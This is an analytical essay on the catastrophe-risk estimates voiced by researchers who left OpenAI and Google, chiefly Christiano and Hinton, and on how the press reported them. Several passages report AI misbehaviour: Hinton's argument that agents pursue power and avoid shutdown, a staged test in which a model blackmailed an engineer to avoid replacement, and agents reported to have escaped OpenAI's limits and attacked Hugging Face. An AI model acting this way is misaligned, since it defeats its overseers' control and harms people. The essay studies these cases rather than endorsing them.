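# Risk estimates voiced by researchers after leaving frontier AI labs

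## What a departing researcher's risk estimate can and cannot show

Since 2021, researchers who left frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general AI models) have publicly estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly at OpenAI, puts "AI doom" at 70%, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Geoffrey Hinton, formerly at Google, gives an estimate of 10 to 20%, according to The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024).

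Kokotajlo's estimate is about five times Hinton's, but the two men were answering different questions, so the figures alone don't show that Kokotajlo is five times as worried.

### Event, period, condition and whose opinion

Such a figure is usually called p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term has no agreed definition. To compare two people's figures, a reader has to know which event each person meant, over what period and under what conditions, and whether each had already adjusted the estimate for other people's opinions.

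People commonly use "doom" to mean any of four events: human extinction, the death of most people, AI takeover, or a badly and irreversibly spoiled future. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not anybody dies. A spoiled future is the broadest category and could include a permanent dictatorship that rules with the help of AI. One contributor to *Taboo p(doom)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, imagines two people with the same p(doom), one of whom expects AI to strip humans for their atoms while the other expects a slow loss of power in which no one dies and everyone may live rather well.

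A person's estimate can more than double depending on which event it covers. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future in that time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which collects experts' figures for an economic model, lists his estimate as "about 50%" and does not separate the two events.

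The periods vary just as much. Hinton's figure covers three decades. Emad Mostaque, the founder of the AI company Stability AI, gave 50% for "an undefined time period". Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said something like 20% when an interviewer asked how likely she was to die from AI before 2100. Christiano's ten years begin when AI makes human labour obsolete, so his figures aren't tied to calendar dates. A longer period can only raise a probability, but by how much depends on when the speaker expects very capable AI. For example, a commenter on Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* says that people who think today's language models will not reach human-level AI, but that whatever does will be hard to align, may have a high p(doom) for 2100 and a low one for 2030.

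A risk estimate may also assume that a particular technology gets built. King's list of possible meanings includes the chance that people die shortly after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level) arrives, and the chance that they die shortly after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that nobody builds the technology. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that answers in earlier surveys varied with the definition of AGI, so he defined it for all 111 of his respondents as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

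A moderate forecast can also sound alarming when it is stated conditionally. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes a 2026 statement in which Christiano expected humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers build it "without more robust alignment". Someone could agree with this and still think a catastrophe unlikely, if they also expect alignment to become more robust in time.

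A speaker may report either a personal impression or an estimate adjusted for what other informed people think. Hinton has put the risk at more than 50% as a personal view and at 10 to 20% after taking others' views into account. That adjustment accounts for much of the gap between his lower figure and Kokotajlo's 70%.

A hypothetical example can show how widely risk estimates based on the same beliefs can vary. A researcher imagines 100 equally likely futures. Somebody builds superintelligence before 2100 in 80 of them, including 20 where it happens within the next ten years. AI systems take over in 36 of the 80. Everyone dies in 20 of those 36, including 5 where it happens within the next ten years.

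- Will AI kill everyone within ten years? She answers 5%.
- Will AI kill everyone before 2100? She answers 20%.
- If somebody builds superintelligence this century, will AI take over? She divides 36 by 80 and answers 45%.

If she gives equal weight to a colleague who puts extinction before 2100 at 10%, her own estimate of 20% becomes an all-things-considered estimate of 15%. A newspaper could print any of these numbers as her p(doom), and a careless reader who saw 5% one year and 45% the next would think something had made her more worried.

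### How hard alignment is

Departing researchers also make claims of a different kind, about alignment itself. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Its difficulty is a question of how much research and time it takes, and of whether developers can stretch present methods to do it or need new ideas. A probability of catastrophe depends on this and on a good deal else. Leaving aside disasters by other routes, such as terrorists who use AI to design a pathogen, a simple version is:

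P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(it is unaligned, if they do) × P(catastrophe, if it is unaligned)

A researcher might believe that ten careful years would almost certainly solve alignment, but expect racing companies to allow only two. She might fill in 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, which multiply to about 50%. Her colleague might consider alignment close to impossible but expect governments to forbid superintelligence. He might fill in 0.2, 0.95 and 0.8, which multiply to about 15%. Her risk estimate is much higher than his even though she is more optimistic about solving alignment. The middle factor doesn't isolate the difficulty of alignment either, because her 0.7 comes almost entirely from how little time she expects companies to allow.

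So nobody can work back from a total estimate to the beliefs behind it. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the total into four component probabilities and looks for values that reproduce well-known people's estimates. With 0.95 for one component and 0.8 for each of the other three, its formula gives 73%, close to Kokotajlo's 70%. Other values would fit equally well, and the paper describes its inputs as rough guesses, only vaguely linked to the experts' own accounts.

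Some speakers separate the two kinds of claim, as Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did in September 2026 posts quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The second remark describes the state of a research programme, and other researchers can dispute it on technical grounds.

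This is probably also the kind of claim to which someone who has just left a lab can add the most. A person from an alignment team knows firsthand how the work is going and how much staff and computing power the company gives it. Their p(doom) combines that knowledge with judgments about whether governments will intervene and whether a takeover would kill people, on which they know roughly what any well-informed outsider knows.

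### Objections to giving a number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these figures measure nothing. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, as a car insurer does, or from a trusted model, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts. They call estimates of AI extinction risk "feelings dressed up as numbers" because there are no comparable past cases and no such model.

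Narayanan and Kapoor point to the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record on ordinary questions, put it at 0.38%. Even a track record would not settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never goes below 1%, and so overstates every very rare danger. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she is worse than a forecaster without this fault. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives a risk estimate is "really just making a wild guess".

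People who are themselves very worried make a different complaint. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* calls a single p(doom) defeatist because it hides what the speaker assumes about society's response. Someone may give a high figure because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it can but won't. If most worried experts hold the second view but the public thinks they hold the first, people may give up on preventing a catastrophe that they could have prevented, and the warning would then help cause it. The supplement favors giving several probabilities, each for a different response society might choose.

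Listeners may also misunderstand what a researcher means by a figure. According to Axios, people inside a lab can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear it as they would an airline engineer's estimate of the chance that the next flight will crash.

Numbers still state a degree of belief more precisely than words do. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% could both call it "a serious risk". A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, another LessWrong discussion, grants that the term "p(doom)" blurs together takeover, extinction and the loss of everything valuable, but argues that anyone who works on preventing takeover should have a good enough model of the situation to give a rough probability of it.

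Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong as an argument about policy, and a legislator should not treat an estimate of 70% as a measurement. It is weaker when the question is what a researcher believed before and after leaving a company, because the researcher's feeling is then the subject of study and a number is a fairly good record of it. Even then, nobody holds such beliefs precisely, so a move from 15% to 20% may reflect only a change of mood, though a move from 10% to 70% surely reflects more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in AI safety circles. If so, a researcher who moves from a lab to a safety organisation has a reason to round their estimate up for the new audience.

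### Concealment, selection and change of mind

When a researcher announces a high risk estimate soon after leaving a lab, one possible explanation is that they held the view all along but could not, or chose not to, state it. They might have been bound by a confidentiality rule, wanted to keep their influence with managers, or felt loyal to their colleagues. Such constraints may continue after they leave. A non-disparagement agreement forbids a former employee to criticise the company, and if it puts their vested equity (shares they have earned the right to keep) at risk, they may speak candidly only when the company releases them from it.

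Selection can skew the risk estimates the public hears even when no one is keeping secrets. More worried researchers may be likelier to leave, and the more worried among those who leave may be likelier to speak to a journalist, so even a small alarmed minority of the staff could account for nearly everyone the public hears from. The researchers who stay are also a selected group. Narayanan and Kapoor note that belief in AI's power to change the world is a main motive for becoming an AI researcher, and that people who believe this can reasonably fear a bad change as well as hope for a good one.

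Alternatively, the researcher may have changed their estimate while still at the lab, perhaps because of a new model or a quarrel over safety work, and resigned as a result. The change could also have come after they left, when they had spent months among different colleagues and no longer had a salary that depended on the company's success.

These accounts lead to different expectations about evidence that somebody could in principle collect.

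| If this is right | The same person before and after leaving | Leavers against stayers | Private records from the time of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Public statements jump at departure, or when a contract lapses; the belief stays level | Little difference in anonymous answers; stayers sound calmer in public than in private | Notes and messages match the later public figure |
| Selection | No jump; anyone who spoke while employed gave much the same figure | Leavers were already more worried when both groups worked there; leavers who keep quiet are less worried than those who speak | Leavers' notes show high figures from early on, and stayers' notes show lower ones |
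| Change of mind | Both the belief and the public statements move, near an event that can explain it | Stayers who saw the same evidence move too, if less; if the change came after leaving, they do not move | Early notes give a lower figure, and later ones may give reasons for the rise |

Comparing researchers who left with those who stayed works only if they had similar jobs. Field asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample and came mostly from a single fellowship, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable, though its direction is expected. If many of those who leave and speak come from safety teams, comparing them with a lab's whole staff would show a large difference even if leaving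 had nothing to do with worry. Leaving also depends on more than how large a person thinks the risk is, because two people with the same estimate can disagree about whether work inside the company reduces the risk.

An all-things-considered estimate can also mislead, because it gives weight to other people's opinions. A researcher surrounded by optimists will report a lower risk than their own impression suggests, and if they then move to an organisation full of pessimists, they will report a higher one. This looks like a change of mind to outsiders, even though the researcher's own impression hasn't changed.

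Public statements alone often won't be enough to tell the accounts apart. A researcher who says little or speaks mildly while employed and raises the alarm after leaving may have concealed their views or changed their mind. If they said nothing at all before leaving, selection is an equally good explanation. Private records from their time at the lab could settle many such cases. A researcher's recollection of having worried for years is weaker evidence, because people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

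## 2019 to early 2023: the first estimates from people who had left OpenAI

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He gave one public risk estimate while he worked there and several after he left.

### An estimate from inside the company

The early estimate comes from August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the transcript of an interview with a small research group that studies the future of AI. Christiano put alignment at "10% doominess". When an interviewer asked what that meant, he explained that the failure to align AI made the future 10% worse in expectation. That is an expected loss, which has two parts:

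expected loss = P(alignment fails) × share of the future's value lost if it fails

Christiano's figure was an expected loss, not the probability of a takeover or of anyone's death. Someone who sees a 10% chance of losing everything and someone who sees a 20% chance of losing half would both answer 10%.

His estimate was also narrow, since it covered only cases in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that isn't trying to. He said this left out "most of the things people normally worry about". It also left out cases in which an aligned AI goes on to build an unaligned one. He thought the risk was above 10% if AI came soon, and he admitted that he had made the number up.

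He based his reasoning on what he called saving throws, a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm. There might be no serious problem, although he thought the odds were about two to one that there was. If there was, developers might cope with it simply by trying. Researchers might solve it on paper beforehand, which he thought had at least a one-in-three chance of happening. People might also decline to build something that would destroy what they value. These chances are correlated, since a society too incompetent to solve the problem is more likely to be too incompetent to hold back, but he thought that together they made a catastrophe unlikely.

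This made him an optimist among people working on the subject. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, described him as "relatively hopeful" and contrasted him with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who thought that alignment was extremely hard. Christiano replied that people often make no progress on a technical problem at first and then solve it after ten years of effort. He said he would worry more if, for example, an AI behaved well only so that it could betray its overseers later, even after a modest effort to prevent this.

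Some readers thought Christiano was less worried than he was. A commenter on the forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* says that the first draft of Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* led journalists to conclude that a sudden or violent AI takeover was fairly unlikely.

### Why he left

Christiano left OpenAI early in 2021. On 27 April he said in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) that he was now working full-time on a new nonprofit of that name. A few days later, answering questions on LessWrong (*AMA*), he explained that he had left largely because he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical problems, and OpenAI wasn't the best place for that. He would probably have gone sooner if a colleague's departure hadn't left him managing the alignment team.

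Several other people had left at about the same time, and he said this was "definitely not a complete coincidence". Many of the colleagues he used to talk to were gone, so he had less to gain by staying. The departures had also shaken up the company's safety work, so it seemed like a good time to give his team a new manager, though he said this might be a rationalization.

None of these reasons concerns the size of the risk. Christiano had signed an exit agreement that forbade criticism of OpenAI, of the kind that became a scandal in 2024, so his lack of complaints about the company is weak evidence that he had none. But he also recommended it to people who wanted to do applied alignment work, which such an agreement wouldn't have required. He thought strong alignment teams inside the labs were valuable partly because humanity might fail through sloppy work at the critical moment, even if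 alignment wasn't especially hard.

### The figures of April 2023

Two years later his estimates reached a much larger audience through Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency. In the first ten minutes of *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (Adams and Hoffman, 2023), published on 22 April, the hosts asked about the catastrophe that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, considers nearly certain. Christiano gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. The SSC Podcast (2023) had listed the same range for him a month earlier.

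He then explained where he differed from Yudkowsky, who expects AI to transform the world extremely fast once somebody develops it. Christiano imagined something more like a year of accelerating change. He said so much would happen in so short a time that a lot of things might feel like AI problems just because they came soon after AI. After this, he said that "overall" he might be "more up to a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. The 50% therefore included disasters that AI systems hadn't chosen or caused directly, and it was conditional on human-level AI already existing.

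Some listeners misunderstood the figures, so Christiano wrote a longer list later that month. The 20% and 46% mentioned earlier come from that list, in which "powerful AI" again means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| When | Figure | Event | Period | Condition or scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019, at OpenAI | 10% | Expected loss of the future's value from failure to align AI | None | Other dangers from AI excluded; higher if AI comes soon |
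| December 2021 | 10 or 20% | Expected loss, as in 2019 | None | Covers both success and failure at alignment |
| April 2023, Bankless | 10–20% | AI takeover, with many or most humans dead | None | None |
| April 2023, Bankless | About 50% | "Doom" | Shortly after human-level AI | Human-level AI exists |
| April 2023, list | 22% | AI takeover | Almost all of it within ten years of powerful AI | Allows for efforts at prevention |
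| April 2023, list | 15% | Takeover by AI that humans built | Before human intellectual work is obsolete | Part of the 22% |
| April 2023, list | 7% | Takeover by smarter AI that an earlier AI built | Later | Part of the 22% |
| April 2023, list | 20% | Most humans die | Within ten years of powerful AI | Powerful AI exists |
| April 2023, list | 11% | Most humans die because of a takeover | Within ten years of powerful AI | Part of the 20% |
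| April 2023, list | 9% | Most humans die for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | Within ten years of powerful AI | Part of the 20% |
| April 2023, list | 46% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Within ten years of powerful AI | Powerful AI exists |

The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for most people dying without one, and 15% for other ways to ruin the future, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. Christiano expected most people to survive in half of the takeovers, because he thought it quite possible that AI systems would care about humans a little. The list agrees well with the podcast, since his 11% for a takeover that kills most people is at the low end of "10 to 20%" and 46% is close to 50%.

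He asked readers not to take the precision of his numbers seriously, describing them as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. He thought only the 15% had much to do with his day job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

In replies to readers, Christiano also wrote that if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, he would put the chance that human-built AI takes over at about 50% rather than 15%. One reader put the risk above 95% if governance failed, because aligning such a system seemed harder than building it. Christiano answered that he had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be, and that he had little sympathy for anyone confident that the problem was either hard or easy to fix.

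### How the press arrived at "50%"

Most of the headlines used the larger number. Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023) printed both figures and the remarks that explain the second. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, which drew on that article, also had the 50% in its headline and the 10 to 20% further down. In The Independent, Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’* (2023) left out the smaller figure and said that Christiano saw a significant chance of "the destruction of humanity".

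Calling Christiano a "ChatGPT creator" was a stretch too. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and OpenAI used this method for ChatGPT. But he had left the company almost two years before ChatGPT came out.

Two other outlets put the smaller figure in their headlines. In the body, Bove's (2023) Fortune article, *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, quoted the 50-50 remark immediately before the 10 to 20% figure, without the explanation that separated them in the interview. Al-Sibai used only the top of the range in the headline, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*. Bankless itself had advertised the episode with Hoffman's *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, which gave a 10 to 20% chance that misaligned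 AI leads to catastrophe and didn't mention 50%.

The 50% figure was the one that later news coverage repeated. In early 2024 Christiano was about to join the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body that would research AI risks and draw up guidelines. That March, the Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described him as predicting a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity, and relayed a report that staff at the institute's parent agency were close to mutiny over his hiring. After the government announced the appointment in April, Ars Technica wrote that he was known for predicting a 50 percent chance that AI development could end in doom, according to Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) gave the same prediction with "would" in place of "could".

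By then the reports had left out the condition that human-level AI exists, and The Daily Beast had described a broad category of bad futures as extinction. Christiano's closest figure to extinction was a 20% chance that most humans die, and nearly half of that came from causes other than a takeover.

### Did his view change?

Christiano's estimates rose from 10% in 2019 to 22% or 46% in 2023 mostly because the later figures cover more, so the increase is weak evidence that leaving OpenAI made him far more worried, or free to admit that he was. In 2019 he didn't count takeovers by AI that other AI had built, so the comparable figure is the 15% from the 2023 list. If a takeover of the kind he counted destroys two thirds of the future's value on average, a 15% probability gives an expected loss of 10%, which was his answer in 2019. If it destroys nine tenths, the expected loss is 13.5%. Christiano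 didn't state an average, but in both cases the difference from 2019 is smaller than the swings he reported from one day to the next.

In an interview on Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), Christiano said that failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He clarified that this figure did not assume alignment had failed, and put the loss close to 100% if people "mess up alignment maximally". He usually pictured failure as slow, with humans understanding less and less of what is going on, like a rich person whose subordinates never quite carry out instructions. In this picture, violence occurred mainly if people tried to take back control.

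He also described dangers unrelated to misaligned AI. AI might speed up history and so bring a nuclear war much sooner, or people might let AI systems do so much of their thinking that they ended up with values they would once have rejected. Outcomes like these make up much of the 46%. He was already considering them in 2021, and the 2019 estimate covered only alignment.

In 2021 he said that the response to Covid had made him significantly more pessimistic. He had hoped that societies would respond well to a crisis that was costly and had everybody's attention. He now assigned a higher probability to AI disasters that unfold slowly while people yell about them, and to doom overall.

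His timelines shortened as well. In the LessWrong session he gave perhaps 25% by 2040 for AI that makes the world economy double every four years. Later in 2023, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave 40% by 2040 and 15% by 2030, though perhaps for a different milestone. He had said in 2019 that the risk was higher if AI came soon, so shorter timelines should have raised his risk estimate somewhat.

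If anything, he had become more hopeful about the difficulty of alignment. In 2019 he gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve it on paper. By 2021 he saw about a 50% chance that anyone could develop an algorithm that looked on paper as if it should just work, though he said most people around him were more doubtful.

His estimate probably rose by a few percentage points between 2019 and 2023, and the rest of the apparent increase came from people asking him about more kinds of bad outcome. In 2021 he guessed that he would disagree with only about 5% of what he had said in two long podcast interviews in 2018 and 2019. He attributed his extra worry to the pandemic, a public event that began while he was still at OpenAI. It seems unlikely that he hid his views while he worked there, because he discussed the risk at length, and gave a number, in an interview he allowed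 AI Impacts to publish while he was on the company's safety team.

### The founders of Anthropic

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016. It also covers Christiano's much greater alarm ten years later. Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and left at the end of 2020. In its announcement, discussed in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, OpenAI said that he and a handful of colleagues planned a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Sam Altman, the chief executive, wished them well.

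Over the following weeks, the thread's participants added more names, including Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Amodei's sister Daniela. A later commenter estimated that 90% of the people discussed there had gone to Anthropic, which the group founded in 2021.

OpenAI's statement didn't mention risk. One participant still took the departures as a sign that OpenAI was making AI more dangerous, and wanted to know what Christiano's team would do before going further. The participant inferred this from who had left, since none of them had given such a reason in the thread.

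Amodei gave numerical estimates later, when he was running Anthropic. In October 2023, he said on the podcast The Logan Bartlett Show that there was a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. His estimate covered misuse by people, organisations or states, conflict between them, and failures of the models themselves. In 2025, he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

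Neither figure is an estimate of extinction, and Amodei gave no deadline for either. His 2023 range is close to Christiano's 10 to 20% but covers many more outcomes. Its nearest equivalents in Christiano's list lie somewhere between the 20% for most people dying and the 46% for a spoiled future. Amodei's 2025 figure is the top of his 2023 range, and he described the event even more vaguely, so it doesn't show that he had become more worried.

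Amodei is also unusual among those who left because he went on to run another frontier lab. An alarming estimate from him could support his company's image as the careful one, but it could also discourage investors. It is hard to say which incentive was stronger.

Anthropic's founders took the danger seriously, but they started another company to build the same technology. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that his group at OpenAI had shared two beliefs, that models would keep improving with more computing power and that making them larger would not by itself give them good values. In its essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, published that March, Anthropic added that some of the worst problems may appear only in models close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Safety researchers would then need frontier models to study, though Anthropic admitted that building them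 could speed up the race.

A total risk estimate doesn't show whether adding another lab with better safety research would raise or lower the risk. A researcher who expects a 25% chance of catastrophe if only the existing labs build frontier AI would still need to know whether the new lab would lower it to 23% or raise it to 27%.

An argument Christiano made in 2021 about his own work helps explain the founders' choice. He said that even if he worked full-time on speeding up AI, he would contribute a small share of that effort, whereas he contributed a much larger share of the alignment work that people would lack if AI arrived early. A participant objected that a few safety researchers might speed up AI as much as a much larger number of ordinary researchers, if they understand its future better than the rest of the field. Christiano also listed ways his research might prove to have done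 harm, including that alignment methods could bring dangerous AI sooner by making it useful to its developers.

The objection is stronger against Anthropic's founders than against Christiano. Brown was the first author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, and Amodei and McCandlish were co-authors, so their work could plausibly change the pace of the whole field.

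## From May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton after Google

Geoffrey Hinton retired from Google at 75. He had worked since the 1980s on neural networks, the learning systems behind nearly all modern AI. He was a vice president and engineering fellow at the company, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and journalists often call the three men the godfathers of AI. The New York Times published his warning about the technology on its front page at the start of May 2023.

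### What he said on leaving

The Times implied that Hinton had left so that he could criticise Google, which he denied on Twitter. According to DW, he wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company "has acted very responsibly".

In an MIT Technology Review interview quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*, Hinton said he wanted to discuss safety without worrying about Google's business, adding, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." He also had good things to say about Google and thought they would be more credible once he had left.

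A year later he gave a fuller account to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). He gave several reasons for leaving, including that he had decided to retire at 75 anyway. He did not mention a contract or a manager silencing him in any of these remarks. He seems to have held back out of consideration for an employer he thought well of. Holding back counts as concealment only if he already held the view, and he said he had held it for about four months.

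### A change of mind in early 2023

Hinton told Thompson that he became "acutely aware" of the existential threat at the beginning of 2023. He was trying to work out how analog computers could run large language models on 30 watts, about what a brain uses, instead of megawatts. For 50 years he had assumed that making AI more like the brain would improve it. This work convinced him that digital computers have an advantage no brain can have. Around March he talked to other people who were frightened, including the machine learning researcher Roger Grosse, and they encouraged him to go public.

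His remarks from the time fit this account. In May 2023 he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. 9to5Google quotes him as saying he had thought such AI was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". His new guess was five to 20 years, according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*. He also told Lazarus he had been unable to sleep for months (*The godfather of AI*, 2023).

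He made at least one public remark about extinction between his change of mind and his departure. In March 2023, CBS News asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and he answered, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." He sounds as if he could have said more.

When people asked Hinton how he could do work they thought might be dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the effort to build the atomic bomb, by saying that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. The Times reported that he no longer said this.

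Hinton fairly clearly changed his mind, mainly about how soon AI would surpass people, and then partly concealed the change for a few months. The evidence is his own testimony, but he gave much of it within months of changing his mind, when he had had little time to misremember. Selection probably explains little about why he left, since he was due to retire. It may explain some of the attention he got, because a retiring pioneer with no regrets would have been a much smaller story.

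### Copies that share what they learn

Hinton's argument begins with how digital networks learn. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects others. Anyone with these numbers can load them onto a thousand machines and get networks that behave identically.

Each copy then works through a different part of the training data and calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and relative amount by which each weight should change to reduce the network's errors. The copies average their gradients and all make the same change. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in both of two copies. The first copy calculates from its data that the weight should rise by 0.04, and the second calculates that it should fall by 0.02. The average is a rise of 0.01, so both copies change the weight to 0.51. Each has now learned from data that only the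 other processed, and because they are still identical, they can repeat the process indefinitely.

People can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because no two brains have the same wiring and one person's strengths would be useless in another's head. They have to use language instead, and a listener must work out how to change their own brain so that they might have said the same sentence. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a second interview with Thompson, Hinton estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits, while networks with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits when they average their gradients. Even one trillion bits is equivalent to ten billion sentences, which would take almost 1,600 years to say at one every five seconds without a break.

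Hinton put it more simply to the BBC when he left Google, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2023). He said it was as if there were 10,000 people, and whenever one of them learned something, all the others automatically knew it. He thinks this is why GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could know so much more than any one person.

The argument so far is about ability, and networks' ability to pool their learning gives no reason by itself to expect harm. Hinton fears harm because of a separate argument about subgoals. An AI agent has to break its task into steps, just as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Gaining power and avoiding being switched off help with almost any task, so a capable agent may pursue both without being asked. Hinton expects people to lose any contest that follows. "I don't think there's any chance of us maintaining control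 if they want control," he told Toronto Life. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he was still making the subgoal argument in September 2026, the month he addressed a briefing for US senators.

The first half of this is well supported, since developers do train large models on many machines that pool their gradients. But the comparison in bits exaggerates the advantage, because much of a gradient is noise or repetition, and people can learn a new idea from far fewer examples than a network needs. The second half is more speculative. Power is useful for most goals, but how strongly a trained system will seek it depends on the training, and the copying argument is irrelevant to that. In the formula given earlier, copying makes it more likely that someone builds superintelligence soon, and subgoals make it more likely that the result is unaligned.

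Any researcher could have put together both halves of Hinton's argument from published work, so his departure gave the public his judgment and reputation but very little inside information about Google.

### What other pioneers think

Hinton told Thompson in 2024 that he and Bengio had "very similar views about the dangers". LeCun, who was then at Meta and has since left, is much less worried. Hinton said the main difference was that he considered AI already intelligent, while LeCun thought a cat was more intelligent.

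In 2025 Thompson relayed objections from LeCun, whom he had interviewed the day before. LeCun argued that large language models won't become powerful enough to be very dangerous, because they learn mostly from text, have no model of the world and cannot plan. He also argued that they are unlikely to turn against people, because somebody would have to design the bad intention into them.

Hinton replied that AI was improving on all those fronts, and that bad intentions could develop through subgoals. His example was a language model that tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off, though nobody had trained it to. He didn't mention that this happened in a test Anthropic had staged, with a fictional company and a model that had few other ways to avoid being replaced. The test shows that a model can find a harmful way to keep itself running, but it is poor evidence of how often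 one would do so in ordinary use.

Thompson also brought up a paper by Apple researchers, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which reasoning models failed as logic puzzles got harder. Hinton thought its readers had drawn the wrong lesson, since a person who gives up on a very hard problem can still reason. Thompson then asked whether a system that gives up on hard problems could ever solve those required to do real harm. Hinton said that depended on how smart the systems became.

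Later events have supported Hinton on this point. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, Constantin (2026) reports Hinton's reaction after AI agents escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hinton recalled that a few years earlier, people had dismissed rogue agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction. Such an attack takes planning, which LeCun had thought these models couldn't do. We still don't know whether such agents would go on to seek lasting power.

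In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of extinction was "not grounded on science". Nvidia profits from rapid AI development, but Huang has a point about at least one prediction. In 2016 Hinton expected AI to be interpreting most medical images within about five years. He now says he was wrong by roughly a factor of three, partly because he underestimated how conservative the medical profession is.

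In that case Hinton expected progress too soon. If his present view is right, he made the opposite mistake about human-level AI, which he thought was decades away until 2023. His record gives good reason to distrust his dates, but less reason to dismiss the danger. Hinton replied to Huang that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

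### How hard he thinks alignment is

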